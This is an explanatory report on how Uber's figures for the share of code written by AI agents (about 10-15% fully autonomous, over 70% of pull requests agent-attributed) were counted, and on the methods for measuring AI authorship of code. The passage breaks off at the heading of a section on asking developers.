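# Uber's AI-generated code figures and what they show about developer productivity

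## How code is written, reviewed and merged at a large company

Uber, the ride-hailing and delivery company, published two very different figures in 2026 for how much of its software AI produces. In May its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said on an earnings call that autonomous agents build about 10% of the company's committed code (Fortune, 2026). In August *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) attributed more than 70% of pull requests to AI agents. Both figures can be true, because an engineer can use an agent for part of a change and write the rest by hand.

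A pull request, which Uber also calls a diff, is a set of code changes that someone submits for checks and review. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task, edits files, runs commands and tests its own changes. The meaning of either percentage depends on the stage of the process at which Uber counts, and on what the agent did at that stage.

### From a request to production

AI Engineer's *Agentic SDLC at Uber* (2026), a write-up of a conference talk by Uday Kiran Medisetty and Adam Huda of Uber, includes an example that takes one feature through most of the usual steps. The feature suggests a pickup point away from the crowd when a rider leaves a busy World Cup stadium. Huda was demonstrating a workflow that Uber is still building, and he had no rollout or test results to report.

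Work starts when somebody decides what a change should do and writes it down as a task. In Huda's example, the team discusses the idea in Slack, a workplace chat program, and brings in Cortana, Uber's internal AI assistant. Cortana looks into earlier events at large venues, drafts two variants of the screen, and lists existing code that the feature could reuse. Nobody has written any code yet, so a figure for the share of code written by AI doesn't include any of this help.

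The engineer or the agent then needs a copy of the code to work on. Uber keeps its code in monorepos, single repositories that each hold the work of many teams. *uReview* (Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) lists six: Go, Java, Android, iOS, TypeScript and Python. Uber says copying the Go monorepo takes roughly 15 minutes and over 40 GB of disk space. That monorepo holds the code for almost 3,000 microservices, small programs that each do one job and exchange data over a network (Vestergaard and Munck, 2024, *Continuous deployment for large monorepos*).

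The engineer creates a branch on that copy, a separate line of work that doesn't affect anyone else's code, and records progress in commits. A commit is a saved set of edits with an author's name and a short message. Git, the program that keeps this history, reports changes as lines added and lines deleted, so correcting one character counts as one line deleted and one line added. Moving a 200-line function to another file normally counts as 200 lines deleted and 200 added, even though the software works the same as before.

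When the edits are ready, the engineer submits them as a pull request, and automated tests begin. Uber's *Painting the Picture* describes how this stage worked for the Go monorepo before 2021. Servers built the changed code, ran its tests, measured how much of the code those tests covered, and reported whether the change had passed. This process is called continuous integration, or CI. In the stadium example, the agent does much of its checking before CI. It fixes faults found by a code scan, launches the app in a simulator, compares a screenshot with the design, and tests the server side in a staging environment, away from real customers. It stops at a draft pull request because all teams share CI capacity and Uber does not want to use it on features that obviously do not work. If CI fails later, another automated system can fix many of the faults.

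The change then goes to review, where another engineer reads it, asks for corrections and eventually approves it. An AI reviewer named uReview also adds comments; in August 2025 Choudhary and colleagues gave its median time as four minutes. People still approved the code in 2026, according to *Building uReview* (2026), AI Engineer's write-up of a talk by Will Bond and Ameya Ketkar of Uber. Bond expected some changes to be approved automatically in the near future. So a person may still have reviewed a change that had "no human authoring".

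An approved pull request joins a queue. Two changes can each pass their tests alone but fail together, for instance when one renames a function that the other uses. To catch such conflicts, Uber verifies every change in a system named SubmitQueue before merging it into the main branch, the shared version that everyone builds on. Uber's engineers also call merging "landing". In this kind of setup, a merged pull request usually becomes one commit on the main branch, so counts of merged pull requests and of commits to that branch tend to be similar. Counts of commits on engineers' own branches can differ from both, because one pull request can contain any number of those commits.

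Vestergaard and Munck explain that once a commit is merged, Uber's deployment system works out which services it alters, builds a new version of each, and moves that version through a series of stages. Teams set the conditions for entering each stage, such as that the version has run long enough in the previous one and that no alerts are firing. When a risky change affects many services, the system starts with the least important ones and halts if a significant fraction fail. In March 2024, Uber was making 11,000 monorepo commits and 50,000 production deployments a week. Because one commit can alter many services, the number of deployments is a poor measure of how much code anyone wrote.

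If a new version causes problems, Uber can roll the service back to the previous one, but the faulty code stays in the monorepo until someone merges a revert, a change that undoes the earlier one. A revert is also a pull request, so the faulty change and its revert add two to a simple count of pull requests. Vestergaard and Munck trace more than half of Uber's incidents directly to code changes. Medisetty lists the revert rate among the quality signals that Uber tracks for its agents.

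Even a successful feature requires cleanup. Once the team has chosen between the two stadium screens, someone has to delete the rejected one and the setting that switched between them. Uber can schedule an agent to do this. Engineers call such routine maintenance toil. The term also covers upgrades and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

### Four ways of working with AI

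Most of the argument about AI shares concerns the editing step, where engineers use AI in four main ways.

Autocomplete, which came first, suggests the next characters or lines as the engineer types, and the engineer accepts or ignores each suggestion. Chat in the editor is used for larger pieces of code. The engineer asks a question or requests a function, reads the reply, and decides what to put in the file. With both tools, a person assembles the change piece by piece.

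With a coding agent, the engineer describes a task instead. The agent reads the relevant files, edits several of them, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The engineer watches and redirects it, and may rewrite parts of the code by hand. Anthropic's Claude Code is one such agent widely used at Uber. *How Uber uses AI for development* (Orosz, 2026) reports that many Uber engineers now run several agents in parallel, each on its own task. The resulting pull request can contain any mix of lines written by the engineer and by the agent.

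A background agent works on a remote machine with no person in the session and returns a finished pull request. Uber's is called Minion. An engineer enters a request on a web page, in Slack or on the command line, and a Slack message arrives a few minutes later when the pull request is ready for review, according to Brezak Brkan's *How Uber Engineers Use AI Agents*, an account of a talk by two Uber engineering leaders. Uber aimed Minion at toil, such as cleanup work and fixes that need a lot of validation, according to Background Agents (2026), which published an interview with Uber engineer Nikhil Ramakrishnan. AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, reports in *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP* (2026), its account of another Uber talk, that Minion produces roughly 1,800 code changes a week.

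The name of the tool does not quite settle who wrote the code. Minion also has an interactive mode, as AI Engineer notes, so an engineer can steer it like any other coding agent. (The payments company Stripe has an unrelated system with nearly the same name. Stripe's *Minions* puts its output at more than a thousand merged pull requests a week with no human-written code in them, all of which people review.)

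### Adoption, volume, throughput and productivity

Companies report the effects of these tools in several units, and readers easily take one for another.

Adoption is the share of people who use a tool in a given period. In March 2026, 84% of Uber's developers were "agentic coding users", according to Orosz (2026) in *What will the Staff Engineer role look like in 2027 and beyond?*. Developers qualified, whether or not they merged any code, if they used agents on the command line or made requests to agents more often than they used tab-completion in the editor.

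Volume is the amount of code, usually measured in lines. In the talk that AI Engineer wrote up, Medisetty said that lines of code per engineer at Uber had doubled in a year. Throughput is the number of pull requests merged per engineer in a given period. It can change at a different rate from volume because pull requests can grow or shrink. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines of code per human-landed diff rose 105.9% in a year, while diffs per developer rose 51%. If both figures cover the same diffs, lines of code per developer roughly tripled (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1), while throughput rose by only about half.

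Productivity is the value of what a company produces per unit of input, and the inputs include AI spending as well as engineers' time. Suppose ten engineers deliver the same features as last year, but their AI tools now cost as much as two more engineers. Output per unit of cost has fallen by a sixth, even though output per engineer has not changed.

The value of a code change is hard to observe. DX's *Uber's journey of measuring AI impact on developer productivity*, the transcript of a talk by the Uber engineers Ty Smith and Abhishek Tibrewal, illustrates this. Tibrewal compares a one-line fix for a crash that affects users in Brazil with a 2,000-line pull request for an internal tool that nobody uses. Each counts as one pull request, and a count of lines would rate the unused tool 2,000 times higher than the fix. Tibrewal thinks pull requests per engineer always measured activity, and were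 a rough guide to value only while people wrote the code.

Another of Tibrewal's examples shows how much the measures can differ. An engineer asks an agent to rename a method in 500 files. Adoption rises by one user at most. Volume rises by at least 500 lines added and 500 deleted. Throughput rises by one pull request, or by dozens if the agent splits up the job. The app works the same as before. The new name may make later work easier, but none of the three counts would measure that benefit.

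### How many engineers Uber has

Uber's public statements do not give an exact count of its engineers, which any per-engineer figure needs. In the talk that AI Engineer published, Bond spoke of thousands of software engineers in hundreds of teams at 12 sites. Medisetty said "a few thousand" at the same conference. Secondary accounts are more precise but disagree. Orosz put the tech function at almost 3,000 people in March 2026, while AAIF wrote of more than 5,000 engineers. They may be counting different groups, but neither explains whom its count includes. Port's *Inside Uber's software factory* (2026), a software vendor's profile, notes that Uber's annual report gives a total of about 34,000 employees but no split by function. All these counts predate 2 September 2026, when Khosrowshahi (2026) announced a staff cut of about 10% in *Building a simpler, faster Uber*.

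In their August 2025 post, Choudhary and colleagues give about 65,000 diffs (pull requests) as a weekly figure in one place and a monthly figure in another. The monthly figure is almost certainly right. They also report that uReview covers over 90% of diffs and processes over 10,000 commits a week, excluding configuration files. That count would be strangely low if 65,000 diffs arrived every week. Lecture slides at Carnegie Mellon University also give 65,000 a month, which is much closer to the 11,000 weekly commits of March 2024.

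Uber merged 65,000 pull requests a month in mid-2025, or about 15,000 a week. That is five per engineer per week if Uber had 3,000 engineers, and three if it had 5,000. The uncertainty about headcount alone changes the estimate by more than the 51% rise in diffs per developer at Meta. Uber can track its throughput from year to year with a consistent internal count, but an outsider cannot do so by dividing one published total by another.

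## The figures Uber has published

Between March and November 2026, Uber's executives and engineers gave at least a dozen figures for AI's part in the company's code. Most belong to one of two series. The lower series is the share of changes that background agents wrote with no human author, which rose from about 8% in March to about 15% in October. The higher series is the share of pull requests that Uber attributes to any kind of agent. Uber has put this share at "more than 70%" every time. A few figures from March fit neither series, and news reports have mistaken one of them for a share of all Uber's code.

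### March: the 31% figure and its correction

On 10 March Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reported that AI had written 31% of all code at Uber. Uber's developer platform team then sent newer data, and two days later Orosz withdrew the 31% figure, which he blamed on a bug in one of the tools. He did not name the tool or explain how the bug had affected the count.

In the new data, the team gave separate figures for two kinds of tool but no corrected share for all code. In editor-based tools such as Cursor and IntelliJ, AI generated 65–72% of the code. For command-line agents such as Claude Code, the share was 100% by definition, because the engineer types instructions and the agent writes all the code. That figure stays at 100% even if the engineer later rewrites half of the file in an editor.

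This matters because engineers were adopting command-line agents quickly. Claude Code usage rose from 32% in December to 63% in February, while use of editor-based tools levelled off. AI writes about two thirds of the code in the editor category, but all code produced with Claude Code counts as AI-written by definition. Moving a task from an editor to Claude Code would therefore raise the overall AI share even if the engineer rewrote just as much of the result by hand.

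### Changes with no human author

Also in March, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, posted figures on LinkedIn for the company's own background agent. According to *Uber CTO says 95% of engineers use AI tools monthly*, a news report on the post, the agent was producing about 1,800 code changes a week, and its share of all changes had grown from less than 1% to about 8%. "There is zero human authoring," Naga wrote, although engineers review and approve the changes.

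ZenML's *Building Internal AI Agent Infrastructure for Software Development at Scale* (2026), a software vendor's summary of Orosz's March article, gives a higher figure, with 11% of pull requests "opened by agents". Both numbers could be right, because Naga's 8% covers only one agent and engineers don't merge every pull request that an agent opens. If the 11% refers to opened pull requests and the 8% to merged ones, agents' pull requests were merged about 30% less often than other pull requests. That is an inference, and Uber has not explained the gap.

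On 6 May Uber gave investors three versions of what seems to be one figure. In the transcript of Uber's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Khosrowshahi's sentence is garbled: "About 10% of our codes now is committed." He then said that autonomous agents had built this code and that Uber checks it before committing it. In Uber's *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), published the same day, he put the share at more than 10% of "production-ready code", while the chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, put it at more than 10% of "code". The three phrases are not equivalent, because production-ready code may not have been merged yet.

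Uber's engineers used a clearer unit, pull requests. *Inside Uber's agent-ready platform behind 11% of merged PRs* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an interview recorded the next day, credits the 11% to Minion. In the undated talk that DX published, Ty Smith said that background agents produced one in nine pull requests with no human authoring, and Tibrewal gave the same fraction for Minion. One in nine is 11.1%, so the interview and the talk probably report the same measurement.

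The executives' "10% of code" is so close to the engineers' number that it is probably a share of code changes too. The share of lines could be quite different. If the average Minion pull request were half as long as other pull requests, 11% of pull requests would contain only about 6% of the lines. Uber has not published a line count for Minion.

The latest figure in this series became public in an interview Medisetty gave Orosz in October. According to Port, which cites the interview, about 15% of production pull requests "go through Minion". That wording is looser than "zero human authoring" because it could also cover pull requests made in Minion's interactive mode, so some of the rise from 11% to 15% could come from a change in what Uber included.

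### More than 70% of pull requests

The higher series starts later. At the AI Engineer World's Fair, Medisetty reported that more than 70% of pull requests "now involve" local or cloud agents, in AI Engineer's words. Naga wrote "attributed to" instead in another LinkedIn post, according to State of AI's *Uber's "Agentic Pods" Show What Happens When AI Moves Beyond Engineering*. Both statements included a count of 2,500 agent skills (reusable sets of instructions for agents), so they probably date from about the same time. By 27 August, when Medisetty repeated the 70% figure on Uber's engineering blog, the count had passed 3,600.

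A news article published the same day as the blog post made the claim stronger. In *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, Mills (2026) wrote that agents were "responsible for" more than 70% of code-change submissions. An agent can be involved in a pull request that an engineer mostly wrote, but few people would call the agent responsible for it.

The abstract of Medisetty's November talk at QCon San Francisco, *Running Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026), still gives the share of pull requests as "more than 70%", now "attributed to coding agents", and puts the number of skills at more than 5,000. The number of skills had doubled, while the reported share of pull requests had not changed. The share may have leveled off, or Uber may have measured it once and kept quoting the result as a minimum.

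Local agents run on the engineer's own computer and cloud agents run on remote machines, so the 70% presumably includes Minion's pull requests. If it does, and if both figures are shares of the same total, then an agent and an engineer both contributed to at least 55% of all pull requests (70% minus Minion's 15%). Uber has not said how much of the code in those pull requests the agents wrote.

| Date (2026) | Speaker or source | Wording | Numerator | Denominator | Merged? |
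|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Orosz (withdrawn 12 March) | "31% of all code is AI-authored" | AI-written code | All code | Not stated |
| 10 March | Orosz, summarised by ZenML | "11% of pull requests opened by agents" | Pull requests opened by agents | All pull requests | Not necessarily |
| 12 March | Uber's platform team, in Orosz | "65-72% of code is AI-generated inside IDE-based tools" | AI-generated code | Code in editor-based tools | Not stated |
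| 12 March | Uber's platform team, in Orosz | "naturally, 100%" | Code from command-line agents | The same code | Not stated |
| March | Naga, LinkedIn | About 8%; "zero human authoring" | Changes by Uber's own agent | All code changes | Implied: engineers approve them |
| 6 May | Khosrowshahi, Uber earnings call | "About 10% of our codes now is committed" | Code built by autonomous agents | Committed code | Probably |
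| 6 May | Khosrowshahi, Uber prepared remarks | "more than 10% of production-ready code" | Code driven autonomously by agents | Production-ready code | Not stated |
| 6 May | Krishnamurthy, Uber prepared remarks | "more than 10% of code" | Code written autonomously by agents | All code | Not stated |
| 7 May | Ramakrishnan | "11% of merged PRs" | Minion's pull requests | Merged pull requests | Yes |
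| Undated | Smith, in DX | "one in nine of our PRs" | Pull requests by background agents | All pull requests | Not stated |
| By August | Medisetty, in AI Engineer | "more than 70% of PRs now involve local or cloud agents" | Pull requests involving an agent | All pull requests | Not stated |
| Undated | Naga, in State of AI | "more than 70% of pull requests are attributed to local or cloud agents" | Agent-attributed pull requests | All pull requests | Not stated |
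| 27 August | Medisetty | "More than 70% of pull requests are attributed to local or cloud agents" | Agent-attributed pull requests | All pull requests | Not stated |
| October | Medisetty, reported by Port | About 15% of "production PRs go through Minion" | Pull requests through Minion | Production pull requests | Probably |
| 16 November | Medisetty, in QCon San Francisco | "more than 70% of pull requests are attributed to coding agents" | Agent-attributed pull requests | All pull requests | Not stated |

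### The press claim about 70% of committed code

Newspapers were printing a similar number for code before Uber's 70% figure for pull requests appeared. By the end of March, The Hans India's *AI Now Writes Most Code at Uber* had reported that "close to 70 percent of committed code" was machine-generated "within standard development workflows". The article attributes its information to an update from Naga, but gives this number in its own words. On 17 April, Tech Newsday's *Uber’s AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges* (2026) repeated the claim without the words about standard workflows, so it applied to all the code Uber commits.

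The number most likely comes from the 65–72% that Uber gave Orosz for editor-based tools. The middle of that range is 68.5%, and "standard development workflows" would be a natural way to describe engineers working in an editor rather than handing tasks to a background agent. The Hans India also repeats the 84% from the same update, again changing the denominator, this time from Uber's developers to "Uber's AI users". This evidence is circumstantial, and Naga may have given a separate figure for committed code.

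If the press figure does come from the editor-based one, it is a mistake to apply it to the whole codebase, where the AI share could be higher or lower. Suppose half of the committed code comes from editor-based tools, and AI writes 70% of that half. Agents write another 20% of the total, and engineers write the remaining 30% in programs that Uber doesn't measure. The AI share of all committed code is then 55% (0.5 × 70% + 20%). If agents instead write 45% of the total and only 5% comes from unmeasured programs, the AI share is 80%. Nobody can work out the actual share unless Uber publishes how much of its code comes from each kind of tool.

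The word "committed" is also a problem because Orosz described code that AI *generated* inside the tools. Engineers delete or rewrite some generated code before they commit, and he did not say whether Uber had allowed for that.

### How many engineers use the tools

Uber's adoption figures are more consistent. In March, 84% of developers were using agents by the definition given earlier, and Naga said that 95% of engineers used AI tools of some kind every month. The prepared remarks in May repeated the 95%. Naga later put the figure at 99%, and on Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 5 August, Krishnamurthy said "near 100% adoption". Since this measure already includes nearly every engineer, it can hardly rise further, even if the way they work changes.

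Uber also tried a stricter measure, the share of engineers who use agents 20 days a month. In the talk published by DX, Tibrewal said this share rose from 7% to 61% in less than six months. He regards the measure as a mistake because Uber wanted to know how deeply engineers were engaging with the tools, but had only measured adoption again. By the time his team realised this, other teams had set targets based on the number, and it was hard to withdraw.

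The fastest growth Uber reports is a sevenfold rise in weekly users of agents among all employees between February and August. Since 63% of developers were already using Claude Code by February, most of the new users probably work outside engineering, so the rise is weak evidence about who writes Uber's code. Mills writes that the number "more than quadrupled" and does not explain why this differs from the figure in Uber's post.

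Krishnamurthy told investors in August that code output per engineer had doubled. He limited the claim to "the measurement that we are looking at right now" and said there was "a lot more nuance" to it. He did not say whether he meant lines of code or pull requests, but Medisetty had reported the same doubling for lines of code.

### What Minion does

The lower series depends almost entirely on Minion, so the kind of work Minion gets affects what the 8% to 15% means.

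Minion runs in a DevPod, a remote development environment that Uber originally built for its engineers. Uber keeps a stock of DevPods running, each with a copy of the code and a search index already loaded, so an agent can start work within seconds. Earlier DevPods each held the code for one language or platform. Uber has since built a larger version containing all its repositories, which lets Minion change an app's screen and the server code behind it in one task.

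When Minion works on its own, its pull request includes a table of the checks it ran, with screenshots. A human reviewer can see what the agent tested but still has to judge whether the change is right.

Some of this work starts without a request from an engineer. Teams can enrol their services in scheduled maintenance, such as removing settings that are no longer needed. Uber can run these jobs on Sundays, when its test servers are less busy, and limit how many of the resulting pull requests engineers review on Monday. It records whether each change is merged and what reviewers write about it, and uses both to improve the instructions for the next run. Medisetty wrote in August that automated agents were starting a growing share of all sessions.

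In the talk published by DX, Tibrewal said that 70% of Minion's tasks counted as toil in early data. His examples were refactoring, bug fixes, configuration changes and the removal of old feature flags (settings that turn a feature on or off). The category is broad, since a bug fix can matter a great deal to customers, but most of Minion's early tasks maintained existing software. Ramakrishnan says Uber deliberately started with boring work that engineers already knew was slowing them down.

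The 70% toil figure is a share of tasks, and one task can produce tens of pull requests. Large mechanical jobs, like Tibrewal's 500-file renaming, are the most likely to be split up this way. If so, toil makes up more than 70% of Minion's pull requests. The toil figure is unrelated to the 70% of pull requests that Uber attributes to agents.

### Checking the denominator

Naga's two March figures can be used to estimate Uber's total number of changes. If 1,800 changes a week were about 8% of the total, Uber was making about 22,500 a week, or roughly 21,000 to 24,000 allowing for rounding in the 8%.

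This estimate is another reason to read the 65,000 diffs in Uber's August 2025 post on uReview as a monthly figure, although Port repeats it as a weekly one. If there were 65,000 changes a week, Minion's 1,800 would have been 2.8% of the total, about a third of the share Naga reported. If the figure is monthly, Uber had about 15,000 changes a week in mid-2025. Reaching 22,500 by March 2026 would mean 50% growth in seven months, which is fast but believable for a company whose engineers were adopting agents at that rate.

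Uber's headcount supports the same conclusion. The Stack's *Practically all of Uber's engineers are on the AI train* puts the number of engineers at 4,500 to 5,000 in August 2026. At that size, 22,500 changes a week would be about five per engineer, and 65,000 would be 13 or 14. If Uber had only 3,000 engineers, as other accounts suggest, 65,000 a week would be more than 20 each.

This reconciliation is an inference from rounded numbers, and it depends on which March percentage belongs with the 1,800. If it is the 11% from Orosz's article, the total was about 16,400 a week, and Uber's volume had hardly grown since the previous summer. A weekly total for 2026 would settle the question, but Uber has not published one.

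### What Uber has not defined

The biggest gap in what Uber has published is how it counts pull requests that a person and an agent write together. Suppose an engineer writes a 400-line change by hand and asks Claude Code to add a 20-line test. This pull request belongs in the 70% if Uber counts any that contain agent-written code, but not if the agent must have written most of the lines, since it wrote only about 5% of them. The choice of rule could change the result a great deal, because at least 55% of pull requests may be mixed in this way.

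The same question applies to the lower series. When a reviewer finds a fault in one of Minion's pull requests, an engineer may fix it by hand before merging. Uber has not said whether such a pull request still counts as having "zero human authoring".

Uber also hasn't said which kinds of AI help are enough for attribution. Medisetty says uReview handles code review for all pull requests, so review evidently isn't enough, or the share would be close to 100%. Repairs are less clear. Uber has agents that fix changes after they fail automated tests, and one of these could add a few lines to a pull request that an engineer wrote alone. Autocomplete is also unclear, because an engineer can accept hundreds of suggested lines without using an agent.

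Large migrations raise a similar problem. Uber has reported more than 250 automated migrations covering nine million lines of code. A migration can use a language model or a codemod, which is a program that rewrites code by fixed rules. Uber has not said whether the total includes pull requests from codemods, or whether it attributes any of them to agents. Thousands of these pull requests in one month could change either percentage.

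It is also unclear whether the 70% refers to pull requests that engineers opened or only to those they merged, and over what period. Uber probably has this information, since Medisetty lists the number of diffs landed and the cost per merged pull request among the measures Uber tracks for its automated agents. Stripe specifies that the count for its own minions, which has since reached 1,300 a week, covers only merged pull requests.

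Tibrewal said his team was sorting pull requests by type, complexity and author (human, agentic or fully autonomous), which could help answer some of these questions. Uber has not published the share of pull requests in each group, or the rule for deciding when an engineer's edits make an agentic change count as human.

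## How the AI share of code is measured

Every AI share of code is a fraction, and whoever publishes it chooses both halves. Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests with 10,000 added lines in total. A background agent writes 10 of the pull requests alone (500 lines). Engineers steering agents produce 60 (7,200 lines, of which the agents write 5,760). Engineers write the other 30 by hand (2,300 lines). The team could publish any of four figures:

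| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous share of pull requests | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |
| Agent-attributed share of pull requests | (10 + 60) ÷ 100 | 70% |
| AI share of added lines | (500 + 5,760) ÷ 10,000 | 62.6% |
| AI share of lines where engineers used AI tools | 5,760 ÷ 7,200 | 80% |

The 10% and the 70% are close to Uber's own figures, but the line counts are invented, so the 62.6% is not an estimate for Uber. The background agent accounts for a tenth of the pull requests but only a twentieth of the lines, because its changes are small. The 80% covers only work that engineers did with agents, so the 2,300 hand-written lines don't lower it.

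To calculate any of these, the team has to know which code the AI wrote. It can look at editor logs, merged code or tags on pull requests, use software that estimates whether AI wrote the code, or ask its developers. Each method is prone to different errors.

### Characters accepted in the editor

The simplest method suits autocomplete. A code editor can log every character an engineer types and every suggestion the engineer accepts. In July 2022, 3% of new characters at Google came from accepted suggestions, according to Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (2022). Two years later Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, put the share at 50% and gave this definition:

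AI share = accepted characters ÷ (typed characters + accepted characters)

The measure excludes pasted text from both the numerator and the denominator, and engineers paste a lot. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AI share of 70.6% without pastes in the denominator and 28.7% with them, for the same four weeks of March 2025. The second figure counts only pastes under 1,000 characters and ignores pastes of whole files. These figures imply that of every 1,000 characters counted, engineers accepted about 287 from the AI, typed about 120 and pasted about 593.

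Neither version handles pasted code well. An engineer may paste a function from another file, which is hardly new writing, or from a chatbot's reply, which is AI output. The chatbot's function lowers the AI share if the denominator includes pastes, and isn't counted if it excludes them.

The formula also wrongly counts suggestions that an engineer accepts and then replaces ten seconds later, because the editor logs them at acceptance and the formula never subtracts them. Deleting old code doesn't change the result, even if deleting it took most of the day. Agents that edit files directly offer no suggestions to accept, so a company that wants to include agents has to add a rule for them.

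Google's engineers used the measure to improve autocomplete, and it works well for that. When they began reusing earlier suggestions to show new ones faster, the AI share (with pastes in the denominator) rose by 41% in relative terms. That increase shows the tool got better at offering text at the right moment, but it is weak evidence of whether Google was producing more software. Tabachnyk and colleagues themselves call the share a proxy for productivity.

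### Lines in the merged change

A company can avoid counting discarded suggestions by waiting until the merge:

AI share = AI-written lines in merged changes ÷ all added lines in merged changes

This is how the team in the example gets 62.6%. JetBrains, which makes code editors, calculates a similar share in its analytics by dividing the lines from AI tools by the total of AI and human-written lines. Git stores the name on a commit but doesn't record which program produced each line, so a company has to log what its AI tools write and match that log to the merged code.

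The measured AI share can exceed 100% if accepted AI lines aren't matched to the code that is merged. *What is the definition of Accepted AI lines*, a help page from the engineering analytics company Span, explains how this happens. Span counts AI lines when a developer accepts them and total lines when the pull request merges. If a developer accepts 300 AI lines, discards them, then accepts and merges another 200, Span counts 500 AI lines and 200 total lines, which gives an AI share of 250%.

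Matching has its own problems because people edit what agents write. Suppose an agent writes a 100-line function and an engineer renames a variable that appears on 40 of the lines. The AI gets credit for 60 lines if the company requires an exact match and all 100 if it allows small differences. Now suppose the engineer instead replaces ten lines that calculated a fare incorrectly. The AI share is 90% under either rule, although the function was useless without the engineer's changes.

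Counting changed lines can overstate AI's share of code when agents edit lines that people wrote. If an agent adds one argument to each of 200 hand-written lines, Git shows 200 lines deleted and 200 added. A simple count attributes all 200 new lines to the agent, even though a person wrote nearly every character. Over several years, small edits like these could cause most of an old program to be counted as AI code without changing much of what it does.

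Generated files can distort the AI share of code. Adding one outside library to a program can cause a package manager to add thousands of lines to a lock file, which lists the exact version of every library the program uses. If an AI agent ran the package manager, a careless count would credit the agent with all those lines. A company can avoid this by excluding generated files from both the AI line count and the total.

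### Tags on pull requests and commits

Uber's 70% figure is a share of pull requests, so it doesn't require anyone to match lines:

AI share = pull requests tagged as agent work ÷ all pull requests

The tag may be a bot account, such as the one the coding agent Devin uses to submit changes. It may also be a trailer, a line at the end of a commit message, usually starting with *Co-authored-by*, that names a co-author. GitHub displays that person or agent as one of the commit's authors. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes a search of author names and trailers for words such as "claude", "cursor" and "copilot", which found 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 repositories. The search ignored capitalization because it varies between agents' trailers. A search like this can also mistakenly count commits by a person named Claude.

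Companies can also use a third source, linking the logs of their own agents' sessions to the pull requests that followed. According to Port, Uber gives each agent an identity and passes along a record of the people and agents behind every request. Uber has not said whether it uses these records to calculate its 70% figure. It could use them to establish that an agent took part in a change, but not how many of the agent's lines survived.

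The main limit of tagging is that it labels a whole pull request as AI or not, without recording how much of the code the agent wrote. In the example, engineers wrote 1,440 lines of the code in the 60 pull requests they made with agents, but those lines don't affect the 70% figure. Engineers also often have to correct an agent's work. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of pull requests made with Claude Code in which 45.1% of the merged ones underwent further changes.

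Missing tags are a more serious problem for researchers who study public code. Claude Code users can replace its signature with any text, and Cursor users can turn off its trailer. In Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, the default setting for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases. A jump in tagged commits may therefore result only from a changed default. Horikawa and colleagues also point to a dataset of 6,618 pull requests supposedly written by humans, 5% of which contained explicit agent identifiers.

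Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 850,157 Claude Code commits in a collection of more than 180 million repositories by searching for both the tool's bot account and its message signatures. Searching for the bot account alone would have found 28,154, or 3.3% of that total. Even the larger number is a minimum, because they could not detect commits that had no trace of the tool.

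Many teams squash a pull request when they merge it, which replaces all its commits with a single new one. If the trailer crediting an agent carries over, the whole change looks like agent work, even if the agent wrote only one commit out of ten. If the trailer is lost, the agent's part disappears. Khosravani and Mockus give squashing as the reason why OpenAI's Codex leaves so few traces in commits. A separate dataset has 814,522 pull requests from Codex, while their own search found 843 Codex commits. Claude Code shows the reverse pattern, with 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. The two sources cover slightly different months, but that can't explain gaps of this size. Counting only pull requests would therefore greatly understate the use of Claude Code.

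Whether a study counts pull requests or direct commits also affects what kind of work agents seem to do. Among the changes by the agent Devin that Khosravani and Mockus could classify, new features made up 45% of pull requests but only 21% of direct commits.

Tags can also overcount. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts a trailer as AI involvement even if a person copied it into the commit message. This is reasonable for finding every change an AI may have touched, but it would be a poor way to estimate how much code AI wrote.

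### Guessing the author from the code

If tags are missing, the code itself may contain clues. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to tell human from AI-written Python functions. Their human examples dated from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed. To get comparable AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and another write a new function from the description. They then ran the classifier on code from GitHub:

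AI share = functions classified as AI-written ÷ all functions classified

By this measure, AI wrote over 30% of new or substantially changed Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024, and 23–24% in Germany and France. Among US developers, the share was 41% for newcomers to GitHub and 28% for the most experienced. The method works without cooperation from developers or their employers, and it can find AI code that nobody disclosed. But nobody can check the individual guesses, because the true author of an untagged function is unknown.

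Horikawa and colleagues tested a related method on commits whose authors they knew, or at least had evidence for. They removed the signatures from agents' commits and trained several detectors to tell them from human ones. Their best detector ranked a random agent commit above a random human commit 86% of the time. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits, so even with a modest rate of false alarms, only 33% of the commits it flagged were agents' work.

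At these rates, in a sample of 10,000 commits that included 590 by agents, the detector would find 293 of the agent commits, miss 297, and wrongly flag about 590 human commits. It would therefore report an agent share of 8.8% rather than 5.9%, and two thirds of the commits it flagged would be human. The real accuracy may be somewhat better, since "human" here means only that a commit has no known AI signature, and some of the false alarms could be agent commits that nobody tagged.

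The detectors identified Claude Code's commits mostly by their messages rather than their code. In a typical repository, the median message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for humans. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits only with human commits of similar size and message length, the detectors' ranking accuracy fell to between 54% and 60%, where 50% is chance. Without that restriction, the detectors also did worse on Claude Code when they had been trained only on other agents. The best detector's score fell from 86% to 52%, and another's fell from 79% to 70%.

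This is a reason not to use the Python estimate's method on 2026 code without new training data, though it doesn't refute the estimate itself, which came from a different classifier working on whole functions. Horikawa and colleagues found that supposedly human commits had changed as well, and that most of the change in coding style came after 2024. Either people now write more like AI or many of those commits contain undisclosed AI code. If people's style has changed, a classifier trained on human code from 2018 would mistake some of their current code for AI code.

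### Asking developers

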